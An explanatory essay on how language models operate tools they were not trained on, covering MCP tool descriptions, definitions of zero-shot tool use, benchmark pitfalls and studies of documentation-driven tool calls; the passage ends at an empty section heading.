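# How pretrained language models use tools they were never trained on

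## How a language model is given a tool

In zero-shot tool use, a language model operates a tool using only a short text description of it, with no demonstrations of the tool and no training on it. For example, a company can finish training a model in spring, someone else can write a program in autumn that opens a greenhouse vent, and the model will often work the vent correctly on its first attempt. The practice has spread quickly since 2023, largely because it saves software firms the cost of retraining a model for every new connection. It also bears on how much the possible effects of AI systems depend on what developers trained them to do, and how much on what other people later connect to them.

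### Language models, pretraining and tool training

A language model is a program that estimates `P(x_t | x_<t)`, the probability that each possible token `x_t` comes next in a text, given all the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words. To write a sentence, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use changes only the context, which is the text the model conditions on at a given moment.

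Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer takes a very large and varied body of text (web pages, books, program code) and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the text well. Tools need not come up at this stage, although the text will include a good deal of software documentation. Tool training comes later and is much narrower. The developer trains the model further on examples that contain tool calls, or rewards it when its calls get a task done. Most commercial models now used with tools have gone through both stages, but the second is optional. According to Microsoft's *understanding openai functions*, a guide for programmers, OpenAI has not trained all of its models to support function calling, its term for tool calls.

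### The four parts of a tool

A tool is a function outside the model that runs when the model writes a correctly formed request for it. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, a study of badly documented tools, define it formally as

```
t = (n, d, p, e)
```

where `n` is the name, `d` the documentation of what the function does, `p` the list of parameters (their names, their descriptions, and whether each is compulsory) and `e` the executable function itself. The name, documentation and parameters together make up the tool description. They are text, and they go into the model's context. The executable is code on some computer, and the model gets none of it.

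Suppose a user makes a request `q` while a set of tools `T` is available. The model then produces a sequence of text `s` with probability

```
P(s | q, T) = P(s | q, (n1, d1, p1), ..., (nk, dk, pk))
```

The right-hand side does not contain `e`, so if a function changed but its description did not, the probability of the model's first call would stay the same. The weights are fixed inside `P`, so they are the same whether the model is given three tools or thirty. The model reads the tool's description as text to condition on, like the user's request.

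If the text `s` contains a tool call, the call has the form `c = (n, args)`, where `n` is the tool's name and `args` are arguments that should match its parameter list. The surrounding application runs the function and adds the result, `r = e(args)`, to the context. The model then continues with text `s'` with probability `P(s' | q, T, c, r)`. This can repeat many times, until the model writes an answer that contains no tool call.

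OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes a flow in which the model returns a call and the developer's application runs the code. The call is only text until then, so it has no effect if the application discards it.

### A greenhouse vent, from description to result

Suppose a grower writes a small program to move motorised roof vents. The grower might describe this tool in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, as shown below. The field names follow *Tools* (2026), a page in the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that programs use to offer tools and their descriptions to any compatible model application.

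```json
{
  "name": "set_vent",
  "description": "Set how far the roof vents of one greenhouse bay are open. Returns the new position and the air temperature.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "bay": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Bay number, 1 to 6"
      },
      "percent_open": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "0 is closed, 100 is fully open"
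      }
    },
    "required": ["bay", "percent_open"]
  }
}
```

The program behind the vent tool might check the two values, signal a motor controller, wait for the vents to stop and read a thermometer, but the model receives only the description. The vent tool is an actuator, meaning a tool that changes something outside the model. A weather lookup is a tool but not an actuator, because it only returns information.

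Now the grower types that it is stifling in with the tomatoes in bay 3, and asks for some air, but with the vents no more than halfway because wind is on the way. The application puts the description and the request into the context, and the model writes:

```json
{
  "name": "set_vent",
  "arguments": { "bay": 3, "percent_open": 50 }
}
```

The model can copy most of this call from the context. The function name has to match the description exactly, or the application cannot tell which function to run. The bay number is in the request. The model has to work out the 50, because the grower wrote "halfway" and only the parameter description gives the scale. A programmer guessing from habit might have sent 0.5, a valid value that would have opened the vents by half of one per cent.

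The application runs the function and appends what comes back:

```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Bay 3 vents at 50%. Inside 34.1 C, outside 22.0 C."
    }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

With the result in its context, the model might tell the grower that the vents in bay 3 are half open and that the air inside should cool, since it is twelve degrees warmer than the air outside. Nothing in the tool description connects an open vent with cooler air, so the model must have learned that connection elsewhere, most likely in pretraining.

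A failed call can also add information about the tool that its description did not give. If the grower had asked for bay 9, the function could have returned a result with `isError` set to true and the text "No bay 9. Bays are numbered 1 to 6." The specification separates these execution errors from protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. It recommends that applications pass execution errors to the model, which can then correct its arguments and try again.

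### How tools reach a model that is already finished

The grower still has to get the description into somebody's AI application. Before there was a common standard, each pairing of an application with an outside system needed its own connecting code. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "M×N integration problem". Ten applications and five hundred tools would need 5,000 pieces of connecting code. A shared protocol reduces the number towards M+N, in this case 510, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* in the Japanese trade publication @IT, which cautions that this is the idealised count.

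MCP divides the work between a host, which is the AI application, and servers, which are programs that offer tools. Inside the host sits one client for each server, to keep up the connection. The sequence in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* runs like this. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with its tool descriptions in the format of the vent example. The host collects the descriptions from all its servers into one register and makes them available to the model. When the model writes a call, the host intercepts it, finds the right server and sends a request such as this one (without the metadata that every real request also carries):

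```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "set_vent",
    "arguments": { "bay": 3, "percent_open": 50 }
  }
}
```

The server runs the function, and the host adds the result to the conversation. The model reads tool descriptions and writes calls in whatever format its developer chose. The host translates between that format and the protocol, so the model never has to handle the protocol directly.

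The list of tools can change during a conversation. A server may notify clients that its tools have changed, and the client then requests the list again and the host updates the tools available to the model. So if the grower installed the vent motors halfway through a conversation, the model could have a new action available at its next step, with no change to its weights. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

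In ReAct (2022), Yao and colleagues prompted a model to alternate short passages of reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search, so that each result could inform the next step. In Toolformer, published early in 2023, Schick and colleagues instead trained a model to insert calls to a fixed set of tools, including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. Adding another tool required more training. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI released a product feature that let models call functions from descriptions. Developers could send GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 a JSON schema for a function and get back a JSON call for their own code to execute (Willison, 2023). David Soria Parra proposed MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026).

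By late 2026 MCP had become the usual way to do this, though how much people use it is hard to measure. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, against somewhat over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads include automated rebuilds of the same program, so they are a poor guide to the number of users. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives a closer measure of actual use, reporting that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August reached 98 times their January level. But it gives no absolute number, and the foundation is hardly neutral. According to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, on the French site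 Developpez, the technology chief of the search company Perplexity announced in March 2026 that it was abandoning MCP internally in favour of ordinary web interfaces. That is a setback for MCP, but much less of one for the practice of describing tools to a model in text, because developers can describe ordinary web interfaces that way just as well.

### How much fits into text

The vent is a convenient example because it has one motor and two parameters, but the same approach works surprisingly often for larger machines. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe ROS MCP, a server that connects models to robots already running the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework for robots. It lets people direct anything from robot dogs to industrial machines in plain language, without changing the robot's code.

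"Already running" means that somebody had written the robot's control software beforehand, and the server only added descriptions to it. Text works reasonably well for telling a robot to walk to the door, but it is far too slow for the many small corrections per second that keep the robot upright, since the model has to write out each call and wait for the result. An engineer can instead put the balancing inside the executable and offer the model a tool called something like `walk_to`. This moves the skill from `P` to `e`, where the engineer has to supply it. A device with no software control cannot become a tool until somebody builds that control.

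During tool training, the developer usually fixes a particular layout for descriptions and calls, and a mismatch with that layout can prevent built-in tool calling. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by a user in the developer forum thread *How to calculate the tokens when using function call*, OpenAI inserts functions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context, in a syntax the model has been trained on. Guo and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini models out of their tests of built-in tool calling because the parser could not process the tool descriptions on their servers. Testing Gemini through ReAct-style prompting worked, so the problem was Google's format rules rather than any difficulty in expressing the information as text.

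Tool descriptions also take up limited context, and Guo and colleagues report that built-in tool calling is usually limited to 128 tools. Applications now work within these limits by searching a catalogue and loading a tool's description only when the model needs it. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports Anthropic's claim that such a search can cut the context tools occupy by more than 85 per cent in setups with several servers. The article adds that nobody has independently verified the adoption figures Anthropic published with this claim.

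An accurate description can also leave out most of what an experienced operator knows. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) says that tool names and descriptions do not cover how to handle specific uses. The company's remedy is to let servers send "skills", written instructions and workflows that the model loads when it needs them. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision also makes more information visible to the model. Servers used to keep track of an ongoing task, such as a half-filled shopping basket, in a hidden session. In their announcement, the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) advise servers to give the model an explicit identifier for the task, which it passes back with each later call. They report that this works better than hidden state because the model can see the identifier.

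### The argument in four premises

These mechanisms invite an argument about what happens when somebody connects a broadly trained model to a new actuator. It has four premises:

1. Interface: people can present a new tool to a finished model as text.
2. Operation: the model can then call the tool correctly.
3. Consequence: pretraining supplies the knowledge of what the calls bring about.
4. Contrast: a narrow system, one whose knowledge covers a single domain (a chess program, say), lacks these advantages.

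The conclusion is that granting a new actuator widens at once what a broad model can bring about, whatever its developers trained it on.

The interface premise is well supported for anything that software already controls, and engineers rely on it daily. It is also the least demanding of the four premises, since a program that wrote random but well-formed calls would move the vents too. In a minimal sense, this would expand the program's action space, the set of actions that it is connected to and able to take. The argument also requires that the model can use the new action for a purpose, such as opening the vents because the tomatoes are too hot and leaving them shut when a storm is coming. The operation and consequence premises cover this ability, and either may hold for one tool and fail for the next, depending partly on how new the tool really is.

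The conclusion about broad models would still hold without the contrast premise. But we would lose the explanation that the gain comes from breadth of knowledge, and so any reason to expect a chess program to gain less from the same vent.

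## What "zero-shot" and "new tool" mean

Whether the operation premise holds depends largely on what counts as a new tool and a correct call. A model that has practised on four weather services needs to generalise very little to call a fifth. Working a greenhouse vent whose scale runs backwards requires more generalisation, but a paper could report either result as zero-shot generalisation to an unseen tool.

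### Zero-shot for one tool and zero-shot for tool use

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" to describe how many demonstrations a model had in its context, where a demonstration is a request paired with the right response. The paper left open whether a model that succeeds has learned the task on the spot or has recognised a pattern from its training. So "zero-shot" described how much help the model got and did not imply that the task was new.

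For tools, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, separated demonstrations from documentation, which explains what a tool does and how to call it without working through a particular task. A prompt can therefore contain a whole manual and no demonstrations. That gives a usable definition. Let `A` be the set of tools that appear in a model's tool training:

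```
zero-shot for tool t:     t is not in A, and the context has a description
                          of t but no demonstration of t

zero-shot for tool use:   A is empty, and the context has descriptions
                          but no demonstration of any tool
```

A model that is zero-shot for tool use is also zero-shot for each tool it is given. The reverse isn't always true, because a model that is zero-shot for one tool may have been trained on thousands of others.

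Papers often conflate these two claims. *ToolForge* (2025) fine-tuned a model to call tools, then reported "zero-shot" results on unseen tool-calling benchmarks. On ToolBench, a large collection of API tasks, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 36.8 to 62.4 per cent. This is good evidence that training on some tools helps with others, but it cannot show what a model does without such training. *LogT* (2026) trained a model to reason about pictures using image tools such as zoom, then gave it a rotation tool it had not been trained on. On rotated pictures, it beat the base model by 21.99 points. This result is zero-shot for the rotation tool, but the model had already been trained to call other image tools.

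Most of the literature tests only the claim about a particular tool. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, compares nineteen methods and benchmarks for tool use. Twelve aim at new tools, and seven of those twelve fine-tune a model on tool use first. To test the broader claim, researchers would need a model with no tool calls in any stage of its training, which is hard to find. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small security model that had no separate tool-training phase but still writes well-formed calls. About 0.1 per cent of its pretraining text consisted of instruction examples, and Santillana credits those examples with activating the behaviour.

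The definition leaves out pretraining because outsiders usually cannot check whether a commercial model's pretraining text included a particular manual. A definition that required the manual's absence could rarely be applied to such models. It is better to treat pretraining as part of the separate question of how new the tool was to the model.

### Degrees of novelty

The least novel kind of new tool is another service of a familiar type. For example, a model trained on four weather services that take a city may be given a fifth that takes a postcode. The fifth has the same purpose and much the same parameters, so the model will often guess correctly how to use it from the other four.

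A familiar tool can also appear under a new name. Hsieh and colleagues renamed Google's cloud commands, and some researchers go further and use meaningless names, such as `Tool_2A3D`. The tool works the same way, but the model can no longer recognise it by name.

Some tools are new by date, meaning they were released after the developer collected the model's training data. Hsieh and colleagues used image models from the previous year as new tools in this sense. We can't tell from the date how different a tool is, though. Next year's version of a weather service may be familiar in every other respect.

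An invented notation makes the form of the input new, but its purpose may still be ordinary. In *tok*, Deja (2026) gave models a plain-text notation for business processes that they had never encountered. The notation, also called tok, restates a standard the models had already learned, so its purpose was ordinary.

The hardest kind of new tool breaks a familiar convention, such as a vent controller on which 0 means fully open and 100 means closed. Old habits usually help or do no harm with the other kinds, but here they produce the wrong action, so a model that sets the vent correctly must have used the tool's description.

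*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several changes of this sort on a model with seven billion parameters. In one test, a tool that had multiplied values by 0.5 during training multiplied them by 0.1 instead, and its description gave the new factor. Another test reversed the order in which two tools depended on each other. The version of the model trained by reinforcement (rewards for correct answers) handled the changed factor better than the version trained on example solutions. Both did much worse with the reversed order, and often followed the old order although the documentation stated the new one. The model was small and trained on 6,050 samples of map queries and simple arithmetic, so these results tell us little about how often the largest current models would make the same mistake. They do show that training on tools can teach a model conventions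 that a later tool breaks.

Another approach is to measure novelty on a scale. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) converts each tool's documentation into a vector, compares test tools with training tools and sorts them into three groups by similarity. A model trained only on correct solutions favoured the most similar tools, even on 330 problems that needed tools from all three groups. The measure is useful, but it would miss the backwards vent. That controller's documentation differs from the ordinary controller's by a few words, so the tool would count as highly similar even though it calls for the opposite action.

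### Levels of success

Choosing the right tool is the least demanding form of success. *MetaToolAgent* (Fang, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 155 tools in seven domains to improve tool selection, and reports gains on unseen tools. *SCRIBE* (2025) claims zero-shot generalisation because a model called an unfamiliar `web_search` tool on 9 of 27 questions written to trigger it. The model did not call the tool on the other 18, and web search is among the most familiar kinds of tool.

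Choosing tools well includes calling none when none is needed. Santillana gave two models prompts that mentioned a shell command or a known security flaw but needed no tool call. One model correctly made no call on 9 per cent of them, and the other on 17 per cent. A test in which every question needs a tool can't detect this problem.

The next level is forming a valid call, one whose arguments match the tool's parameter list. Loose scoring can miss this level completely. Santillana found a benchmark that gave credit when a model only named a tool in its prose, and two models scored 0.660 and 0.650 on it. A stricter check required a call with sensible arguments that were not copied from the training answer. One model passed on all six examples, while the other failed on every example at every training stage tested. The models had been trained on these tools, but the same scoring would be just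 as misleading for new ones.

Better benchmarks also show that a model can choose the right tool and still call it incorrectly. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) scores these two steps separately on six sets of tools from outside the model's training domains. The model averaged 0.87 for naming the right function and 0.59 for the arguments. On one part of ToolBench, the scores were 0.82 and 0.36. A valid call may also be wrong, as a value of 0.5 would have been for the grower's vents.

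Many useful jobs take several calls, with the result of one feeding the next. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), for instance, tools return lists of JSON records but expect their inputs in the format of a database query, so the model has to convert between them. Small error rates add up quickly. If a model gets each call right with probability `p`, and errors are independent, it completes `k` calls in a row with probability

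```
p^k,   for example 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59
```

Real errors are not independent, because an early mistake stays in the context and can lead to others, as Lv and colleagues point out. A helpful error message can also let the model recover. For both reasons, a score on single calls is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Eight of the twelve works on new tools in the survey by Qi and colleagues use only a single call.

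The most demanding level is achieving the intended effect. According to Qi and colleagues, some benchmarks, such as AppWorld and τ-bench, check the state of a simulated application after the model has finished, while others, such as ToolBench, check the sequence of calls. Checking the state is closer to what the user cares about, and it gives credit to a model that reaches the goal by an unexpected route. But it covers only the state of the software, and a controller may record "50%" while a broken linkage keeps the vents shut.

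A model can also produce the correct form while misunderstanding the task. Deja's models wrote valid tok for 85.7 to 100 per cent of the texts, but their agreement with the expected order of activities was only about 0.35 to 0.53 on a scale up to 1, and it was no better in a format they already knew. For actuators, the argument requires models to produce the right effects, not just the correct form.

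### Four hard cases

Suppose a model's first call fails, an error message comes back and its second call works. Nobody has demonstrated the tool, so this is still zero-shot, but the model no longer depends on the description alone. Careful testers report the score on first calls separately from the score after feedback. Error messages also differ in how much they reveal. In some of their training, Lv and colleagues returned only basic error codes. In one of their tests, they returned messages of the form "ID 1024 is deprecated, use ID 2048", which give the model the right value. A message that contained a complete, correct call would effectively be a demonstration. *Toolcompass* (2026) treats trial calls as a source of feedback that unfamiliar tools require. This seems right for practical use, but learning by trial is a different ability from reading a description, and it is riskier when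 the tool is an actuator.

If the description contains an example that pairs a request with a complete call, the use is one-shot. By this standard Deja's tests were one-shot, since the reference page given to the models included a worked example. A sample value, such as "Date, for example 2026-05-01", does not make the use one-shot, because it only explains a format and the model still has to work out the rest of the call. The distinction matters less in practice than in experiments, because people who write real tools have good reason to include examples.

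If the tool's manual is public and the model read it in pretraining, the use is still zero-shot, but the tool is not new. The pretraining text may also contain thousands of calls that programmers posted in code and forum answers. A simple control is to remove the description and run the test again. If the model still calls the tool correctly, it did not need the description. Hsieh and colleagues ran this control on their renamed commands, and the models mostly failed without the documentation.

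The source of the knowledge matters less for the practical conclusion about actuators, because a model that works a pump from a remembered manual is still using a pump that nobody trained it to use. The source does matter if we want to predict what the model will do with a pump that has no public manual.

The last case is a new program that the model reaches through a command line, a general-purpose tool it already knows well. The model's tool call may be just `run_command` with a string of text, and almost any string makes a valid call. The use can be zero-shot for the program without being zero-shot for the command line, so a test should score the command inside the string. Familiarity with the command line does not always help, either. One model that Hsieh and colleagues tested set a port with `-P`, as the common Linux program `scp` requires, when the renamed command required `--port`.

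### How researchers establish that a tool is new

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test material or something very close to it. Researchers guard against it in several ways, each of which misses different cases.

Renaming a real tool takes little work and preserves its logic. There is some evidence that names help models recall what they have memorised. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), researchers changed the inputs to published programs but kept the original names in the code, and models occasionally gave the outputs for the old inputs. Renaming removes that cue but not the knowledge, so a model that recognises an old cloud command from its description can still use everything it knows about the original.

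A further problem with meaningless names is that they remove the information a good name carries. *Hell or High Water* uses undescriptive names so that a model has to consult the documentation. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with "func" and a number, performance dropped slightly on one dataset and collapsed on two others. *Hammer* (2024) reports a sharp drop for a small model trained to call functions, even though the descriptions still contained all the necessary information. Failure after renaming is harder to interpret than success, because it may mean that the model had relied on memory, or only that it reads descriptions badly.

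A tool's release date can be stronger evidence that the tool is new to a model, because a tool released after every stage of training, including any later tool training, cannot have been in the training data. But companies update hosted models, so a newer version may have been trained after the tool came out. The model may also have seen a beta version, an earlier release or a competitor's near copy.

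Models won't have trained on an invented tool before its inventor publishes it, though the next generation may train on it afterward. Even an unpublished tool can resemble things in the training data, because people build new notations out of old parts. For any model trained on program code, that data will have included keywords, indentation and arrows like tok's.

The most common method is a held-out split, in which researchers train on some tools and test on others. *Toolcompass* states the condition formally:

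```
U_train ∩ U_unseen = ∅
```

This means only that no tool is in both sets. As *Toolcompass* notes, the unseen tools may share functions with the seen ones, so the fifth weather service would count as unseen. A split also controls only the researchers' own training, not what the model learned in pretraining or in tool training by its original developer. The same limit applies to ToolLLM, which Qi and colleagues cite for its results on a disjoint set of APIs.

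Held-out tools can also leak into training as negative examples. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) trains a system to find the right set of tools for a request, and a tool held out as a right answer could still appear in training as a wrong one. A stricter test also removed held-out tools from the negative examples and gave comparable results, so the leak had little effect in this case. The distance between training and test tools mattered more. On one measure, the system scored 79.48 on held-out tools, 75.35 on held-out categories and 72.83 in a different domain. The paper calls all three zero-shot. In other work, "unseen" can refer only to the details in a prompt. Santillana's 238 new prompts contained unseen entities, such as new internet addresses, but the models had trained on the tools.

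A convincing test would combine these methods, for example by using an invented tool that breaks a convention, running a control without the description and reporting first calls separately. Most published results fall well short of this, so it helps to ask what a success would prove in each case. The table assumes that the model has had some tool training and is given an accurate description of the tool but no demonstrations.

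| Kind of new tool | Choosing the tool | Forming a valid call | Completing several steps | Achieving the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New service of a familiar kind | The model can match a request to a type of tool it knows. | It can fit a practised pattern to a new parameter list. | It can use the new service within a familiar routine. | It can replace one service with another. This proves little about unfamiliar tools. |
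| Familiar tool under new names | It can recognise a purpose without the usual name. | It can copy new names from the context, perhaps while remembering the old logic. | It can follow a known procedure under new names. | Its knowledge of the original tool's effects survives the renaming. |
| Tool released after training | It can see a use for a product absent from its training data. | It can call the product from its description, unless an older version used the same format. | It can combine the product with tools it already knew. | Developers need not have foreseen a product for the model to use it. |
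| Invented notation | Very little, if the description states the purpose plainly. | It can pick up a new form from the context. | It can keep to the new rules as results accumulate. | It can carry out a familiar purpose in an unfamiliar form. |
| Tool that breaks a convention | It can follow the description when the name suggests something else. | Very little on a reversed scale, where the wrong number is also valid. | It can plan from the stated rules against its habits. | It can use the description to correct its expectations about what an action will do. |

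## Using a tool from its documentation alone

The most direct test of the operation premise is to give a model the manual for a tool that can't have been in its training data, then count how often the model uses the tool correctly. Hsieh and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. Most of their results come from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. That model is long obsolete, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the comparisons between conditions are still useful.

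### Manuals and demonstrations

When Hsieh and colleagues ran their study, engineers usually taught a model to use tools by putting a few solved examples in its context. The study varied the examples and the documentation separately, giving the model from zero to 16 examples, with or without documentation. The model then wrote a short program, essentially an ordered list of tool calls, for other software to run. Hsieh and colleagues tried this on six tasks and scored four of them. For the other two, image editing and video tracking, they only showed sample outputs.

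Three of the scored tasks came from existing benchmarks. ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, many with a picture, and the model had seven tools, such as a search engine and a detector for text in images. TabMWP consists of maths problems about tables, for which the model had nine tools. In NLVRv2, the model gets two images and a statement about them, and must use a set of 20 functions to determine whether the statement is true. The table's last column gives the score of an earlier system that relied on demonstrations.

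| Task | Neither documentation nor demonstrations | Documentation only | Earlier system with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 78.25 | 79.91 | 79.20 |
| TabMWP | 84.13 | 92.69 | 93.88 |
| NLVRv2 | 0.00 | 63.40 | 69.1 |

The tools hardly mattered on ScienceQA. A model prompted to reason step by step without this set of tools scored 78.54, so documentation could add little. TabMWP is better evidence that documentation helps, because there it raised the score by more than eight points and brought the model close to a system that used 16 demonstrations.

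The score of exactly zero on NLVRv2 almost certainly means that the model wrote no programs that ran, since a program that always answered "true" would be right some of the time. The documentation taught it the notation, but the 63.40 it then scored is modest, because random guessing gets half of such questions right. Mistakes by the vision functions probably account for part of the shortfall. Even with 12 demonstrations, the earlier system scored only 69.1 with its version of these functions.

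Results also varied widely with the choice of demonstrations. With two demonstrations, the earlier system averaged 43.1 on NLVRv2, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points across different pairs. Documentation avoids this problem because nobody has to choose which tasks to illustrate.

However, some of the documentation did more than describe the tools. For ScienceQA, Hsieh and colleagues warned the model that the image captioner was often inaccurate and should be avoided unless necessary. They wrote the NLVRv2 documentation themselves and included sample calls, plus a right and a wrong way to use one function. A sample call without a request falls somewhere between a description and a demonstration, so calling this "zero-shot" is slightly generous.

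### Two hundred renamed commands

Small sets of tools with obvious names are not much of a challenge, so Hsieh and colleagues also built a larger test. They renamed 200 commands for managing Google's cloud services, changing `gcloud` to `llmcloud` and usually `create` to `make`. They made the same changes in Google's manuals, but deliberately left in web page clutter such as stray links. They wrote 50 questions, each needing at least two commands. One question was how to deploy a program that reads text from images and run it every two hours.

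The manuals for 200 commands would not fit in the model's context. A simple keyword search therefore picked the ten most relevant ones for each question, and the researchers cut the text to at most 600 words. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision `P` (the share of the model's commands that were right) with recall `R` (the share of the required commands that the model gave):

```
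F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.13 without documentation or demonstrations, mostly from ordinary Linux commands such as `touch` that some answers also required. Five to 15 demonstrations raised its average score to at most 0.19. Documentation alone raised it to 0.45. With both, it scored slightly lower, at 0.42 to 0.44. Documentation raised the score of an older model, text-davinci-002, from 0.02 to 0.37, while its average with demonstrations alone never exceeded 0.05.

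The mistake with the `-P` flag shows why the demonstrations helped so little. The examples in the prompt often showed how to copy data but not how to set a port, so the model used `-P`, as in `scp`. When it had the manual instead, it correctly wrote `--port`. It also created a "topic" before sending messages to it, which the command required but the question had not mentioned.

The manuals did better partly because of coverage, since fifteen demonstrations can't illustrate 200 commands, while the keyword search could fetch a manual for whichever command the question was about. The result doesn't show that a description of a command is more useful than an example of the same command, and later work suggests the opposite.

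An F1 of 0.45 also means that the model got a large part of the job wrong. The score compares commands with a reference answer, though, so it may penalize different solutions that would have worked. Scores rose with manual length up to 600 words, then fell. Hsieh and colleagues attributed the drop to the trouble models had with long texts at the time.

### Combining new vision tools

Hsieh and colleagues also gave gpt-3.5-turbo three image models that had come out within the previous year. GroundingDINO finds an object in a picture from its name, Segment Anything (SAM) traces the object's exact outline, and XMem follows an object through a video. The documentation presented them as functions with these inputs and outputs:

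```
BETTERLOC (GroundingDINO):  image, object name      -> box around the object
BETTERSEG (SAM):            image, box              -> objects with outlines
TRACK (XMem):               video, list of objects  -> tracked objects, frame by frame
```

When the model was asked to replace a bench with a blue sofa, it wrote a program that located the bench, traced its outline and had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, paint a sofa in its place. Grounded-SAM, a popular project that programmers had just released, used the same design. When the model was asked to track a cat in a video, it located and outlined the cat in the first frame and passed the result to the tracker, as another new project, Track Anything, did. Hsieh and colleagues call these pipelines re-inventions and see potential in them for "automatic knowledge discovery".

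That seems too strong, since the documentation contained much of the answer. `BETTERSEG` needs a box and `BETTERLOC` returns one, so the order of the calls is obvious, and the sample code for `BETTERSEG` shows them in that order. The tracker's entry gives its input as the objects in the first frame and includes a note on how to extract a single frame from a video. The researchers also showed a few successes but reported no failure rate.

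TaskMatrix, another system of the time, could edit images in the same way, but its programmers had written the whole pipeline in advance and offered it to the model as a single function. Hsieh and colleagues gave the model only the separate tools and left it to combine them. So if tools have clear inputs and outputs, their developers don't have to anticipate every useful combination, and a new tool can give a model more than one new action.

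### A notation learned from one page

The models in Deja's study of tok, the invented notation for business processes, are three years newer. Each got a written description of a process and had to express it in tok. A process for cooling a greenhouse might look like this:

```
tok 1.0 "Cooling a greenhouse bay"
pool farm "Tomato farm"
  lane grower "Grower"
    start hot "Bay too hot"
    user forecast "Check the forecast"
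    xor windy "Is wind on the way?"
    user half "Open the vents halfway"
    user wide "Open the vents fully"
    end cooling "Bay cooling"
flow hot -> forecast -> windy
flow windy -> half "yes"
flow windy -> wide "no"
flow half -> cooling
flow wide -> cooling
```

This task resembles filling in one long argument that must follow strict rules, though it isn't itself a tool call. A program then reads the text, and an undefined name or a malformed line makes it unusable.

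The models had a one-page reference with one worked example. A checking program returned the errors and warnings for each answer, and the model could make up to four attempts. The 87 process descriptions came from two existing datasets, 42 from PET and 45 from PMo. For comparison, the models also wrote the same processes in BPMN XML, the familiar standard that tok is based on. Deja converted every tok answer to BPMN XML so that both sets of answers could be checked against the same outside rules.

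The table gives the result for PET first and PMo second. Every model wrote valid XML for every description, so the table has no column for XML validity.

| Model | Valid tok (%) | Flow F1 in tok | Flow F1 in XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.8 / 100 | 0.503 / 0.425 | 0.493 / 0.425 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.6 / 95.6 | 0.510 / 0.355 | 0.530 / 0.371 |
| Beam | 96.4 / 93.3 | 0.530 / 0.380 | 0.543 / 0.415 |
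| gpt-oss 120B | 85.7 / 91.1 | 0.422 / 0.349 | 0.462 / 0.347 |

Flow F1 measures whether the activities come in the right order. It matches activities in the model's answer to those in a reference solution by name, then compares which activities follow each other. Invalid answers score zero. Scores are about as low in XML as in the new notation, so the difficulty must come mostly from the task, or from the references, since each records only one person's reading of a text that may allow several. The weaker models produced somewhat fewer valid answers in the new notation, but none of them lost much fidelity.

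The validity figures count success on any of the four attempts, which makes them less impressive than they look. Deja reports that the models needed 1.2 to 2.3 attempts on average, depending on the model and the format. This allows a rough estimate of how the first attempts went. Let `f1` be the share of descriptions for which the first attempt drew a complaint from the checker, `f2` the share for which the first two both did, and `f3` the share for which the first three did. If the loop stops once the checker has no complaints, then

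```
average attempts = 1 + f1 + f2 + f3,   with f1 ≥ f2 ≥ f3

so   (average - 1) / 3  ≤  f1  ≤  average - 1
```

The checker flagged at most 20 per cent of first attempts where the average was 1.2 attempts, and at least 43 per cent where it was 2.3. Some of these flags were only warnings, but in the worst case the model plainly relied on the checker a good deal. That case was probably gpt-oss 120B writing tok, because Deja reports that this model needed more attempts for tok than for XML and used nearly twice as many tokens.

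Further checking helped. When the models could call the checker as a tool, under instructions to fix every error and warning, 97.6 to 100 per cent of their tok was valid. (In the XML version of this test, Beam usually sent the checker an empty request, apparently because of the name of a parameter.)

Deja designed the notation and wrote the reference page, and had good reason to make both easy for a language model. Most tools have worse documentation. The study also didn't test models writing tok without the reference, so we can't tell how much of the syntax they might have guessed from keywords like `start`, `end` and `flow`. It is best read as a test under favourable conditions, in which capable models needed very little text to start using an unfamiliar format.

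### What has to be in the manual

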